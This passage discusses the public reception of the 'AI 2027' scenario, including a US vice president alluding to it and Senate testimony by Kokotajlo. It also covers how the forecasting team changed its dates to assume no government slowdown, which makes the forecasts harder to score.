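*AI 2027* has reached powerful people. tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa*, which relays a Guardian article, reports that US Vice President J.D. Vance alluded to it in an interview about the race with China. The psychologist Gary Marcus called it a work of fiction. On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee, according to the AI Futures Project. If Congress now passed a law that delayed the most advanced models, the scenario's timeline would look too fast, even though the scenario might have helped cause the delay. The scenario could also encourage the race it warns about by convincing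 each side that the other is close to superintelligence.

In August 2026 the team addressed part of this problem by changing what it forecasts. Its dates now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, without governments slowing it down. Readers no longer have to guess how much political delay the dates include, but the forecasts are harder to score. If a milestone comes late after a government has intervened, the team can say that its assumption did not hold, and nobody can observe when the milestone would otherwise have come.
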